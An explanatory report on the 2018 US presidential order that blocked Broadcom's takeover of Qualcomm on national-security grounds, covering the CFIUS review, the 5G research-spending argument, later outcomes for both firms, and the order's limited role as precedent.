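# The 2018 US order blocking Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, and its use as a precedent for protecting AI and chip firms

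## How was Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm stopped?

On 12 March 2018 President Donald Trump prohibited Broadcom, a chipmaker legally based in Singapore, from taking over Qualcomm, an American chip designer, on national security grounds. Broadcom's offer of about $117 billion would have been the largest technology deal in history. Broadcom withdrew it two days after the order. By then the two firms had signed no agreement, and Qualcomm's shareholders had not yet voted on the board candidates through whom Broadcom hoped to gain control.

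### The companies, the committee and the law

Qualcomm, of San Diego, was the dominant maker of smartphone chips and also earned money by licensing its patents. Broadcom sold chips for data-centre networks, set-top boxes, storage systems, smartphones and mobile base stations. The law firm Freshfields, in *President Trump blocks Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm despite re-domiciliation efforts* (2018), traces Broadcom's Singapore registration to a merger two years earlier between Avago, a Singapore firm, and an American company also called Broadcom. The merged group traded on Nasdaq, had American institutions such as BlackRock and Vanguard as its largest shareholders, and kept a second headquarters in San Jose, California.

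5G is the fifth generation of mobile-network technology, which operators were preparing to introduce in 2018. A phone from one maker has to work on network equipment from another, so companies meet in standard-setting bodies to agree on technical rules for all 5G equipment, and each argues for its own inventions. A patent becomes standard-essential when the standard includes the invention it covers. Every manufacturer then needs a licence, because nobody can build conforming equipment without using that invention. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Letter From Treasury Department To Broadcom And Qualcomm Regarding CFIUS* (2018) described Qualcomm as the leading company in 5G standard setting and noted that its licensing business paid for its large research budget.

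The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses for national-security risk. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other members are the Secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and two White House officials. The committee considers whether the buyer, or someone acting through the buyer, has the intent and capability to do harm, how vulnerable the American business is, and how national security would suffer if that vulnerability were exploited. Buyer and seller normally sign a binding agreement before filing a joint notice with CFIUS, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *President Trump halts Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm* (2018). CFIUS can require changes to a deal or recommend that the President block it, but it cannot block a deal itself.

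The President's power comes from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which requires him to make two findings first. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin summarised them in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement by Secretary Mnuchin on the President's Decision Regarding Broadcom's Takeover Attempt* (2018). The first is that there is credible evidence that the foreign party, once in control, might take action that threatens to impair national security. The second is that no other law, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a broad emergency statute, provides adequate authority to deal with the threat. The first finding is a low bar, because the President needs evidence only that harm might follow, not that it is likely or that the buyer intends it. The statute also leaves "national security" undefined and gives a list of factors to consider, which Freshfields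 points out is open-ended.

### The offer and the fight for the board

On 2 November 2017 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, stood beside Trump at the White House and announced that the company would move its legal home to the United States. Four days later Broadcom (2017) made an unsolicited proposal to buy Qualcomm for $70 a share, with $60 in cash and $10 in Broadcom stock. This was 28 per cent above Qualcomm's share price before rumours of a bid began. Qualcomm's board unanimously rejected the proposal.

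In December, according to the chronology in the National Law Review, Broadcom nominated 11 candidates to replace all of Qualcomm's directors and began asking shareholders for proxies, which are authorisations to vote on their behalf. It later reduced the slate to six. If elected, the six would still form a majority of the board and could approve the merger agreement that the existing directors would not.

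Broadcom raised its offer to $82 a share in February, and Qualcomm turned that down as well. Qualcomm then increased its own bid for NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, to about $43 billion, and Broadcom responded on 21 February by cutting its offer to $79. AFP's *Broadcom lowers offer for Qualcomm as takeover saga continues* (2018) valued that last offer at nearly $117 billion. Other totals differ mainly because some include debt and because they refer to offers made on different dates. The November proposal was worth $130 billion including $25 billion of net debt, or about $105 billion without it. Adding the same debt to the $79 offer gives roughly $142 billion.

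Although the bid was hostile, the two companies were negotiating by late February. Qualcomm (2018) reported on 26 February that a meeting three days earlier had brought progress on everything except price, and that its board had approved sending back a marked-up draft of the merger agreement. The directors still held unanimously that even $82 a share undervalued the company.

On 29 January, Qualcomm filed a notice with CFIUS without Broadcom, asking the committee to review Broadcom's solicitation of proxies. The filing worked as a takeover defence. Hogan Lovells notes that once CFIUS accepted that it had jurisdiction, the law required it to assess the security risks in full. It also notes that because Qualcomm filed alone, the committee first saw the transaction from the target's point of view.

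Members of Congress also raised concerns about the bid. On 26 February Senator John Cornyn, a sponsor of a pending bill to widen CFIUS's powers, wrote to Mnuchin asking for a review, and Representative Mike Gallagher and several colleagues sent a letter on 1 March. Both letters dealt with 5G. Senator Tom Cotton raised concerns with the Treasury and later warned against giving Chinese companies "a leg-up in the race to develop 5G", in a statement quoted in Kinney's *Citing security, Republicans support CFIUS review of Broadcom bid for Qualcomm* (2018). The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom/Qualcomm Fight* (2018), thought that this pressure partly prompted CFIUS's next step. But it cannot have prompted the committee's initial interest, because CFIUS had met to discuss the bid in January, weeks before Cornyn and Gallagher wrote, according to sources cited in the Oman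 Observer's *US security panel discussing Broadcom's Qualcomm bid* (2018).

### The interim order

On Sunday 4 March, two days before the shareholder vote, the Treasury filed its own agency notice. The notice widened the review from the solicitation of proxies to the whole takeover. The same day, CFIUS issued an interim order, which pauses a transaction while the committee investigates.

CFIUS's *Interim Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Qualcomm, Inc. by Broadcom Limited* (2018) required Qualcomm to postpone its annual meeting for 30 days and leave the votes for directors uncounted. Qualcomm could not accept a merger agreement with Broadcom or take any step towards accepting one. Broadcom had to give CFIUS five business days' notice before taking any action toward redomiciling, and both companies had to report to the committee every week. A day later, CFIUS's *Modification of Interim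 Order* (2018) instead required Qualcomm to open the meeting on 6 March as planned, adjourn it at once, and hold the vote on 5 April.

The Treasury gave the unclassified reasons in a letter of 5 March. The main one was that a weakened Qualcomm would leave an opening in 5G for China, and Huawei in particular.

In a statement that day, Broadcom (2018) accused Qualcomm of having "secretly filed" its January notice to entrench its directors, and complained that Qualcomm had not mentioned the filing at either of their two meetings in February. Qualcomm called the accusation misleading. Kinney reports that Broadcom acknowledged having answered questions from CFIUS about its board nominees, which narrows the complaint considerably. Broadcom knew about the committee's inquiry but says it did not know who had requested it.

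### The race to redomicile

CFIUS has authority only over acquisitions by foreign persons, and Broadcom was about to stop being a Singapore company. In a statement on 5 March, Broadcom said it expected to finish redomiciling by 6 May, after which its purchase of Qualcomm would "not be a CFIUS covered transaction", meaning one that the committee has the power to review. The committee had itself encouraged the move, since Broadcom's promise to redomicile had helped it win clearance in 2017 to buy Brocade, a California maker of network equipment.

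The public learned of the requirement for five days' notice only when Qualcomm disclosed the text of the interim order. Roumeliotis (2018), in *U.S. has ordered Broadcom to give notice of steps to redomicile*, read the requirement as a sign that CFIUS knew Broadcom could contest its jurisdiction after moving to the United States. On Friday 9 March, Broadcom petitioned a Singapore court to convene a shareholder meeting on 23 March to approve the move, and still gave 6 May as its target for completing it. On Monday 12 March, it announced that it would finish by 3 April. Broadcom would then be an American company two days before Qualcomm's postponed vote, whereas under the May timetable it could still have been a foreign company at the time of the vote.

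Broadcom also tried persuasion, promising a $1.5 billion fund to train engineers in the United States and writing to members of Congress to present itself as American in all but legal domicile, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector* (2018).

CFIUS objected to the faster timetable. In a letter dated Sunday 11 March, Aimen Mir, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, wrote that Broadcom had broken the interim order "on at least three separate occasions" by taking steps towards redomiciliation without the required notice. Tech Monitor (2018) quotes two of these occasions. Broadcom had filed a definitive proxy statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. It had also made filings with the Singapore court "just three hours" after asking CFIUS for an emergency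 waiver, although CFIUS had told it that the request was still under consideration. The interim order gave CFIUS three business days to answer such requests, and silence did not count as consent.

Broadcom denied any breach, arguing that it had disclosed the redomiciling process publicly since November and had communicated with CFIUS directly. This defense is weak under the interim order's published terms. The order required advance notice of any action, which general publicity about the plan does not provide, and the court petition came only five business days after CFIUS issued the order. Broadcom may have given some notice in communications that remain private, but its request for a waiver suggests that it knew it needed permission to move faster.

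More seriously, Mir wrote in the letter that the investigation had "so far confirmed the national security concerns", and that CFIUS would consider referring the matter to the President unless new information changed that assessment. In Reuters' *U.S. says Broadcom review confirms security concerns*, Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the letter "obviously a poison pill", the usual term for a device that makes a company too expensive to take over. AFP's *US could block Broadcom's takeover of Qualcomm, officials warn* (2018) reports that Broadcom replied on Monday 12 March that it had never planned to acquire Qualcomm before redomiciling, and that national security was therefore no obstacle to closing the deal. Trump signed the order that day.

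### The order of 12 March

The order fills little more than a page of the Federal Register, under the title *Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* (2018). It opens with the two findings that Section 721 requires, in wording close to that of the statute. Its main provisions are these:

- Broadcom may not take over Qualcomm, and may not carry out "any substantially equivalent merger, acquisition, or takeover", directly or indirectly.
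- None of the 15 people on the proxy card that Broadcom filed on 20 February may stand for election to Qualcomm's board, and Qualcomm may not accept votes for them.
- Both companies must abandon the takeover immediately and permanently and certify to CFIUS in writing when they have done so. Until then they must send a certificate of compliance every week, with a description of their efforts and a timetable for what remains.
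- Qualcomm must hold its delayed annual meeting within ten days of giving shareholders notice.
- Nobody may use another transaction or device to get round the order.

Trump also reserved the power to issue further orders about the two companies, and authorised the Attorney General to enforce this one.

Broadcom had been preparing to redomicile to the United States, but the order's wording ruled out a bid after the move as well. The prohibition covers Broadcom's partners, subsidiaries and affiliates, including a named California corporation, so a bid through an American entity would have been banned. A second attempt after redomiciling would have been covered by the ban on any "substantially equivalent" deal. The order also disqualified many more people than the six candidates Broadcom was asking shareholders to elect.

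The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* (2018) does not mention 5G, China, Huawei or the alleged breaches of the interim order. According to its preface, the President acted after reviewing a recommendation from CFIUS, but the document does not include that recommendation. The government's reasons for thinking Broadcom dangerous are in the letter of 5 March.

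Broadcom (2018) withdrew its offer and its board nominees on 14 March. It said that it was disappointed but would comply, and it continued its move to Delaware. Its shareholders approved the move on 23 March, the same day Qualcomm reconvened its annual meeting. The Singapore High Court confirmed the move on 2 April, and Broadcom (2018) announced its completion on 4 April, 23 days after the President's order. CFIUS had originally postponed Qualcomm's vote to 5 April, so if the government had let the 30-day delay run, Broadcom would have been an American corporation by the time of the vote.

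### An unusual block and a disputed jurisdiction

The Broadcom order was the fifth time a president had used this power, and the first time against a buyer that was neither Chinese nor Chinese-owned. In 1990 George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state-owned firm to sell a Seattle aerospace company. In 2012 Barack Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon, and in 2016 he stopped a Chinese-owned buyer from acquiring the American business of a German semiconductor company. In 2017 Trump blocked a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor.

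The case also moved unusually fast. The President issued the final order six weeks after Qualcomm's notice and eight days after the interim order, while a CFIUS case usually takes months. Axios, in *White House blocks Broadcom's proposed purchase of Qualcomm*, called the intervention unprecedented because there was no agreed deal to review.

Lawyers were troubled that CFIUS had acted against a proxy contest before any transaction had been agreed. The committee may review transactions that could result in foreign control of an American business, and Kirkland & Ellis saw a "colorable argument" (one plausible enough to put to a court) that it had gone beyond its own regulations. On this view, shareholders who elect directors are not selling their company. In the interim order, CFIUS treated the proxy contest and the draft merger agreement as parts of a single effort, in which Broadcom sought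 a majority of the board so that the board would approve the merger. The word "could" in the law favours the committee's reading. It is less clear why the vote itself had to wait, since the interim order separately barred Qualcomm from accepting any deal. The answer depends on whether electing six directors chosen by a foreign company already amounts to control, and Broadcom maintained that its nominees were independent.

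The other dispute was over Broadcom's move of its legal home to the United States. Freshfields argued that the President had prohibited a deal that would, within weeks, have been between two American companies, and that Broadcom was American in much more than its headquarters address. *President Trump and CFIUS Were Right to Halt Broadcom's Hostile Takeover Attempt*, a reply from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organisation, argues that if a new registration were enough to end a review, NORINCO, one of China's main weapons makers, could domicile itself in the United States and then bid for the American missile manufacturer Raytheon without scrutiny. It adds that a change of domicile does not necessarily remove CFIUS's jurisdiction over a review that has already begun.

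The NORINCO example shows that registration alone does not settle whether a company is foreign, but it does less to support the case against Broadcom. NORINCO would remain under Chinese control wherever it registered, so it should still be treated as foreign. By the same test of ownership and control, Broadcom looks more domestic than its registration suggested in March 2018, because it had American institutional shareholders and a board and management made up almost entirely of Americans. Kirkland & Ellis wrote that CFIUS decides who counts as foreign based on the facts of ownership and on formal and informal control, and on that basis Broadcom could have been judged either way. The courts were unlikely to settle the question. They cannot review the President's decision itself, although a 2014 ruling in *Ralls*, the Oregon wind-farm case, allows them to examine the process by which CFIUS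 reaches its determinations. Broadcom complied with the order instead of bringing such a challenge.

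## Why would a Singapore company's purchase have helped Huawei?

The government gave its only detailed public answer in the letter of 5 March 2018, which Aimen Mir of the Treasury wrote for CFIUS and which Qualcomm published the next day. Mir did not accuse Broadcom of planning to pass secrets to Huawei. In his account the damage would come through Qualcomm's research budget, in five steps:

1. Broadcom would borrow heavily to buy Qualcomm and would run it for short-term profit.
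2. Qualcomm would then spend less on research.
3. With less research behind it, Qualcomm would lose influence over the technical standards for 5G.
4. Chinese companies, and Huawei in particular, would compete to fill the gap.
5. Chinese dominance in 5G would harm the security of the United States.

This technological-leadership argument holds that a takeover can threaten national security by weakening a leading American firm and letting a rival country move ahead, even if no secrets change hands. The argument is less certain than any one of its five steps, because all of them have to happen. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the one before it had happened (an invented figure), the chance of all five happening would be about 33 per cent. A government might still reasonably act on a one-in-three chance of a grave loss.

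### The evidence in the letter

The U.S. Treasury Department wrote that Qualcomm usually ranked second among semiconductor companies in research spending, after Intel, and that this spending was the source of American strength in the standards bodies. Broadcom had lined up $106 billion of debt financing, which would have been the largest corporate acquisition loan on record. Mir expected that debt to increase the pressure for quick profits. He also thought Broadcom's statements pointed to a "private equity"-style direction, a reference to investment firms that buy companies with borrowed money and often cut costs to repay it. He cited press reports that Broadcom had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over a dozen years, and added that it had cut research after its recent purchases. Huawei, by contrast, had raised its research spending and owned about 10 per cent of 5G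 essential patents, he wrote.

Mir applied the committee's usual formula, in which risk depends on threat (the buyer's intent and capability), vulnerability and consequence. The published case is strong on vulnerability, since Qualcomm led a field the government cared about and was a supplier it trusted. The case is weak on threat, because a plan to cut costs shows no intent to harm the United States and Mir did not allege any.

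Part of the answer may be classified. Mir wrote that the concerns were classified "in significant part", and that they related partly to Broadcom's "relationships with third party foreign entities", which he did not name. Freshfields guessed that he meant Huawei, but found the threat remote because both Broadcom and Qualcomm already did business with Huawei. Kirkland & Ellis thought Broadcom's business in China seemed unrelated to the bid, but noted that CFIUS considers a buyer's whole record of dealings with foreign parties that worry the government. Business with China in general could not have set Broadcom apart, because customers there accounted for 65 per cent of Qualcomm's own revenue in fiscal 2017. That figure is based on where Qualcomm delivered its products, so it includes sales to foreign brands that assemble their phones in China.

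Mir also worded the public case cautiously. He wrote that the takeover "could pose a risk", that the debt "could increase pressure", and that CFIUS would "continue to assess the likelihood" that Qualcomm would be weaker under Broadcom. Six days later he told the companies that the investigation had so far confirmed the concerns, but the government has never published the evidence.

The letter also raised a concern unrelated to 5G standards. Qualcomm held a security clearance for its facilities and was the only supplier under some classified Defense Department contracts, and Mir warned that an interruption in supply could damage national security. The law firm Sheppard Mullin concluded in *Why CFIUS Intervened In Broadcom* that the government's trust in Qualcomm clearly did not extend to Broadcom. This concern is easier to defend than the argument about Huawei because it rests on existing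 contracts, but it is a weaker justification for a complete ban. CFIUS often clears a purchase on condition that the buyer guarantees supply to the government, and a buyer with large debts has little reason to turn away a paying customer.

### Would the debt have cut research?

A rough calculation shows the size of the burden. Suppose, for illustration, that Broadcom had borrowed the full $106 billion at 4 per cent a year. The interest would have been:

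$106 billion × 0.04 = $4.24 billion a year

Qualcomm spent $5.485 billion on research and development in fiscal 2017, so the interest would have equalled about 77 per cent of its research budget. The assumed rate is within the 1.80 to 4.47 per cent that Qualcomm was paying on $11 billion of notes issued in May 2017. At those rates, Broadcom's interest would have been between $1.9 billion and $4.7 billion. Broadcom was borrowing almost ten times as much as Qualcomm had, and would probably have paid a higher rate.

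The merged company would have had both firms' profits to pay the interest from, so the money would not all have come out of research. But the interest, at $4.24 billion, was more than Qualcomm's operating income in fiscal 2017, which was $2.6 billion after two antitrust fines and a royalty dispute with Apple. It was less than the $6.5 billion Qualcomm had earned the year before. The merged company could therefore have managed the debt in a good year but would have struggled with it in a bad one, which supports Mir's claim that the debt would create pressure.

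Qualcomm described the same mechanism when it warned investors about its own borrowing. If cash ran short, it might have to "reduce or delay planned capital or operating expenditures". It had no debt in 2014 and about $21.9 billion by September 2017. In fiscal 2017 it also announced dividends of $2.20 a share, more than the $1.65 it earned. The difference between an independent Qualcomm and Broadcom was therefore one of degree.

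The figure about acquisitions is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that makes one very large purchase will have a high ratio of acquisition spending to research spending even if its research budget is growing. A better comparison is the share of revenue that each firm spent on research. Broadcom spent about $3.3 billion of its $17.6 billion revenue on research in fiscal 2017, or 19 per cent, according to its annual report, while Qualcomm spent 25 per cent. If Broadcom had reduced Qualcomm's share to match its own, Qualcomm's research budget would have fallen by about $1.3 billion, or roughly a quarter. That would have been a serious cut, but Qualcomm would still have had one of the larger research budgets in the industry.

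Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, answered the charge in a letter to members of Congress on 9 March. Broadcom (2018) called the idea that it would slash 5G funding "completely unfounded" and pledged to make the United States the global leader in 5G. It said it had a record of investing in the "core franchises" of the companies it bought, and that Qualcomm's would be 5G. A buyer paying $117 billion for a leader in mobile chips does have good reason to protect what makes it valuable. But Tan gave no research budget and did not say how long he would maintain it. His promise also allowed deep cuts outside the core, in the long-range projects that Mir was worried about.

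The $1.5 billion training fund does not fill that gap. Radio engineers would be useful to the whole industry, not just Qualcomm, and the fund was a little over a quarter of Qualcomm's research spending in a single year.

Tan's plans for patent licensing were the other reason to expect cuts. He had called Qualcomm's licensing model "broken" without explaining what he would replace it with, and Mir feared that a change would remove the money that paid for research. Qualcomm took in $5.6 billion from licensing in fiscal 2017, slightly more than it spent on research. Broadcom replied that this revenue came from "predatory and anticompetitive practices", and that other innovative firms paid for their research without breaking the law. Regulators in South Korea and Taiwan had just fined Qualcomm about $927 million and $778 million. If Broadcom was right about the practices, courts and regulators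 might have cut off that revenue whoever owned Qualcomm.

Qualcomm's licensing revenue fell by 30 per cent in fiscal 2017, partly because of a one-off arbitration award to BlackBerry, but its research spending rose by 6 per cent. This suggests, though only from one year, that research spending need not follow licensing revenue from year to year. Qualcomm had $38.6 billion in cash and securities to cushion the loss. A company owing $106 billion would have had much less room to raise research spending after such a fall.

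### From a weaker Qualcomm to a stronger Huawei

The later steps of the argument have less support in the letter. Mir wrote that China "would likely compete robustly to fill any void". But Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea were also large contributors to 5G and would have competed to fill it too. Huawei would have benefited from Qualcomm's loss only to the extent that it beat these rivals, and Mir gave no reason to think that it would win most of what Qualcomm lost.

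The standards body 3GPP approved its first 5G specification in December 2017 and the fuller version in June 2018, before any cut by Broadcom could have affected the engineers' work. The danger was therefore to later versions of 5G and to whatever followed it. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Reuters, in a report carried in Bloomberg News' *Qualcomm takeover could pose national security risk* (2018), that the American military feared there would be one dominant player in all of these technologies within ten years, "and that's essentially Huawei".

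Mir dealt with the final step, from Chinese dominance to harm, in one sentence that referred to "well-known" concerns about Huawei. Those concerns were mainly about equipment, because a government that does not trust the maker of its network may fear spying or sabotage. Owning patents in a standard brings royalties and an early understanding of the technology, but no access to anyone's calls or data. Mir did not explain the longer-term connection between patents and equipment, which is that royalties fund research and a country without strong suppliers of its own may end up buying from a rival.

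### Security or industrial policy?

In his letter to Congress, Tan supported the claim that Broadcom was really American by noting that 90 per cent of its shareholders and more than half of its workforce were in the United States. These facts weaken the suspicion of divided loyalty, but they don't answer the argument about debt and research, because American owners can cut research as easily as foreign ones.

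Critics of the decision could use the same point. Freshfields observed that an American private equity firm might load Qualcomm with just as much debt, or change its licensing in the same way, and CFIUS would have no power to stop it. If the harm does not depend on the buyer being foreign, using a law about foreign buyers to prevent it looks like industrial policy, in which a government supports chosen companies or industries for economic ends. Freshfields added that the Federal Trade Commission, the competition regulator, was already examining the deal and was well placed to judge whether it would reduce innovation. Hughes Hubbard noted that CFIUS's reasoning could extend far, since it treated as a concern even the possibility that a foreign buyer might later make a business decision that helped China compete.

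Defenders of the order have a good legal answer. Under Section 721, the President and CFIUS are to consider a deal's effect on American technological leadership in areas that affect national security. Congress added that factor in 1992, long before 5G was a concern. The government may also use a power against one source of a harm even if the power doesn't cover the others. Congress chose to have CFIUS review only foreign purchases, and the committee has to work within that choice. The Federal Trade Commission could have asked whether customers would get fewer new products, but it had no mandate to ask whether China would gain.

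This settles whether the government was allowed to consider Qualcomm's lead, but not whether blocking Broadcom was a good way to protect it. The order kept one buyer out but did not require Qualcomm to keep investing. Anyone who believed the argument about research would also want to know what Qualcomm's existing owners did with the company afterwards.

### What happened to the two companies

Qualcomm (2025) reported research spending of $6.67 billion for the nine months to June 2025, more than in the whole of fiscal 2017. At a yearly rate, that is an increase of about 60 per cent since 2017, roughly twice the rise in American consumer prices. Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time* puts revenue for fiscal 2026 at $43.1 billion, up from $22.3 billion in 2017. Research therefore fell from 25 per cent of revenue to about 20 per cent, close to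 Broadcom's own ratio in 2017.

Qualcomm also paid out a great deal to shareholders. In July 2018 it gave up its purchase of NXP because China had not approved it, and announced a plan to buy back up to $30 billion of its own shares, more than five years of research spending at the 2017 level. It had about 1,474 million shares outstanding in late 2017. Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2018) gives 1,212 million a year later, a drop of 18 per cent, and its *Form 10-K* (2026) gives 1,070 million in November 2026.

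Qualcomm has kept paying out cash to shareholders. The investor news site AlphaStreet reports that almost all of the company's record $12.8 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2025 went to them. Qualcomm (2026) reports that it spent another $5.4 billion on buybacks in the first half of fiscal 2026 and authorised $20 billion more. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid for its research, so these payments were not cuts to research. But they show that an independent Qualcomm chose to return money it could have invested, which was part of what Mir feared from Broadcom.

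Broadcom kept buying companies, mostly in software, the largest being VMware for about $69 billion. It cut staff and raised prices at VMware, much as Mir's description would suggest. Yet its annual reports show that it spent $9.3 billion on research in fiscal 2024. That was about 18 per cent of revenue, almost the same share as in 2017, although some of the increase in spending came with the companies it bought. Broadcom also became one of the main suppliers of AI chips. It helps Google and other large customers design their own AI processors and sells the networking chips that connect them in data centres. Its AI revenue reached $20 billion in fiscal 2025. This fits Tan's claim that Broadcom invests in the products it regards as core, and counts against the idea that its style of management could not keep an American firm at the front of a difficult technology.

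Huawei gained ground in patents even though Qualcomm stayed independent. By the early 2020s most published counts of 5G patents put Huawei first. These counts are rough, because companies declare for themselves which of their patents are essential to the 5G standard, and nobody checks most of the declarations. Mir did not explain how he reached his figure of 10 per cent.

In October 2026 Huawei (2026) announced that it and Qualcomm would license patents to each other for several years. Huawei describes this as their first agreement to cover 5G, according to TechSpot's *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei* (2026). Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's American patents in computing, AI and networking, if regulators approve. Accounts differ on who pays whom for the licences. TechSpot cites a Nikkei Asia report that Qualcomm will for the first time pay to use Huawei's patents,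 but also cites the analyst Anshel Sag, who replied that the only confirmed payments are for the patents Qualcomm is buying. On either account, Qualcomm's independence did not keep Huawei from becoming a major owner of 5G technology.

None of this shows what would have happened if Broadcom had bought Qualcomm. Huawei might have advanced faster against a weaker competitor, or it might have done just as well. The debt might have led to cuts in Qualcomm's research, or Tan might have protected 5G as he promised. Broadcom later succeeded in AI chips, but it might have invested less in them if it had needed to repay $106 billion borrowed for Qualcomm. Other events also affected how Qualcomm and Broadcom fared. Apple settled its royalty dispute with Qualcomm in 2019, which restored much of Qualcomm's licensing income, and demand for AI chips grew after 2022, which neither Tan nor Mir had argued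 about.

The largest of these events was the American campaign against Huawei. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to the company, and in 2020 it extended the controls to chips made abroad with American tools. The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), describes these measures as part of a wider change in policy. Officials had long trusted the United States to stay ahead by innovating faster than its rivals. Under Trump they began to use American control over chipmaking tools and software to hold back Chinese firms, first the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and then Huawei.

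The Broadcom order came a few months before the action against Fujian Jinhua. It relied on the older power to refuse a foreign buyer, but it already served the newer purpose of keeping the US ahead of China in a particular technology. If the aim was to hold back Huawei, the export controls were more direct because they cut Huawei off from chips it needed, while the order could at most preserve one of its competitors.

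## Did the decision become a precedent in US law and practice?

The order of 12 March 2018 set no legal precedent. Steven Mnuchin said the same day, in a U.S. Treasury Department statement, that the decision rested on facts "related to this particular transaction only". He was partly reassuring Broadcom's American employees and other foreign investors, and a press statement could not have restricted later presidents anyway. The way Section 721 works is a stronger reason to conclude that the order set no precedent.

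A government decision can serve as a precedent in practice even if it binds nobody. Officials can reuse an argument that worked once, and lawyers advise clients based on what the government did last time. The Broadcom order has had some successors in this sense, but fewer than one might expect from its fame.

### Why the order binds nobody

The Broadcom order does not bind later presidents the way a court's published reasons can bind lower courts, because Section 721 requires the President to make two findings afresh for each transaction. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a California maker of video wall equipment. The Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025) opens with "There is credible evidence that leads me to believe", the same wording as in the Broadcom order. Trump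 did not compare the two cases, and the statute did not require him to.

A disappointed buyer also cannot ask a judge to enforce consistency. The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), brought by Ralls, the Chinese-owned wind-farm company that had notified CFIUS only after its purchase. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that judges may review the procedure behind a presidential order but not the decision itself. It found that the government had violated the Constitution by depriving Ralls of its property without showing the company the unclassified evidence against it. The government must tell a company what action it is taking, show it that evidence and let it reply, but need not disclose classified material or the President's thinking. If CFIUS gives the company this chance, the President does not have to give it again.

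These rights would have been of little use to Broadcom. Ralls had a strong claim because it already owned the wind farms, while Broadcom had no merger agreement and no control of Qualcomm. If Broadcom had won in court, it might only have seen the unclassified file before the president issued the same order again.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Ralls* may still leave room for one challenge. The court compared Section 721 with the law on foreign terrorist organisations, under which judges can review whether a group is foreign but not whether it threatens national security. A company about to move its legal home to the United States could argue that judges should also be able to review whether it is foreign. The court did not have to decide that point, and Broadcom never raised it.

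The Jupiter order led to the Justice Department's first lawsuit to enforce a presidential decision under Section 721, filed in February 2026 after Suirui missed the deadline to sell. The Congressional Research Service describes the case in *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Both sides agreed that the court could not review the President's findings. The Justice Department also argued that the district court could not hear the companies' complaint about unfair procedure. The judge disagreed and heard it, but found that CFIUS had done enough by disclosing its concerns and unclassified evidence. On 26 May the court placed Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court. The companies had appealed by 29 May (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*). The precedent that mattered in this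 dispute was *Ralls*, which gives companies a right to a fair procedure but no right to the same treatment as an earlier buyer.

### The leadership argument in later rules

Later rules often mention technological leadership, but most of that language originated before the Broadcom order. In 1992, Congress added a factor to Section 721 that covers a deal's potential effects on "United States international technological leadership in areas affecting United States national security", and Mir gave this factor unusual weight in 2018.

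The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (FIRRMA) became law in August 2018, five months after the Broadcom order. Section 1702 lists six additional factors that CFIUS may consider. The first is whether a deal involves a "country of special concern" that has "a demonstrated or declared strategic goal of acquiring a type of critical technology" affecting American leadership in areas related to national security. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that the list is a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and imposes no duty.

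This wording fits a Chinese state-backed buyer much better than it fits Broadcom. Mir feared that China would gain without acquiring anything, and he did not claim that Singapore had a strategy of acquiring American technology. Another item on the list is closer to his argument. It covers how foreign control affects the "capability and capacity of the United States" to meet its security needs, including through the loss of skilled workers. But Congress took most of that phrase from the original 1988 version of Section 721.

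The timing also counts against the simple explanation that the Broadcom case produced the law. Latham & Watkins (2018), a law firm, traces FIRRMA to bills introduced in both houses of Congress in November 2017, partly in response to Chinese investment. The November bill, the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017*, already defined a "country of special concern". Broadcom made its first offer that same month, and CFIUS wrote its letter about 5G the following March. The bill may even have influenced the Broadcom review, because Senator Cornyn was already sponsoring it when he asked Mnuchin to review the deal.

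FIRRMA did clarify the legal basis for one tool used in the Broadcom case, by stating expressly that CFIUS may suspend a proposed or pending transaction while reviewing it. This practice too predated the case, as CFIUS had issued an interim order against Ralls in 2012.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14083, of September 2022, is closer to Mir's reasoning. Biden directed CFIUS to consider technologies "fundamental to United States technological leadership and therefore national security", including microelectronics and artificial intelligence. He also told the committee to consider a buyer's ties to third parties, which is similar to Mir's concern about Broadcom's foreign relationships. However, Biden presented the order as elaborating on factors already in the statute, and it gave CFIUS no new jurisdiction. By 2022 officials also had to consider pandemic chip shortages and several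 years of conflict over Chinese technology, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they drew on the Broadcom case.

In February 2025 Trump issued a memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, which sorts investors mainly by their connection to China. He wrote that restrictions on investors would ease "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence from" China's "predatory investment and technology-acquisition practices". Investors from allied countries would get a fast track, while CFIUS would restrict Chinese-linked investment in technology and other strategic sectors. This differs considerably from the reasoning of 2018, since a buyer entirely independent of China could still cut research.

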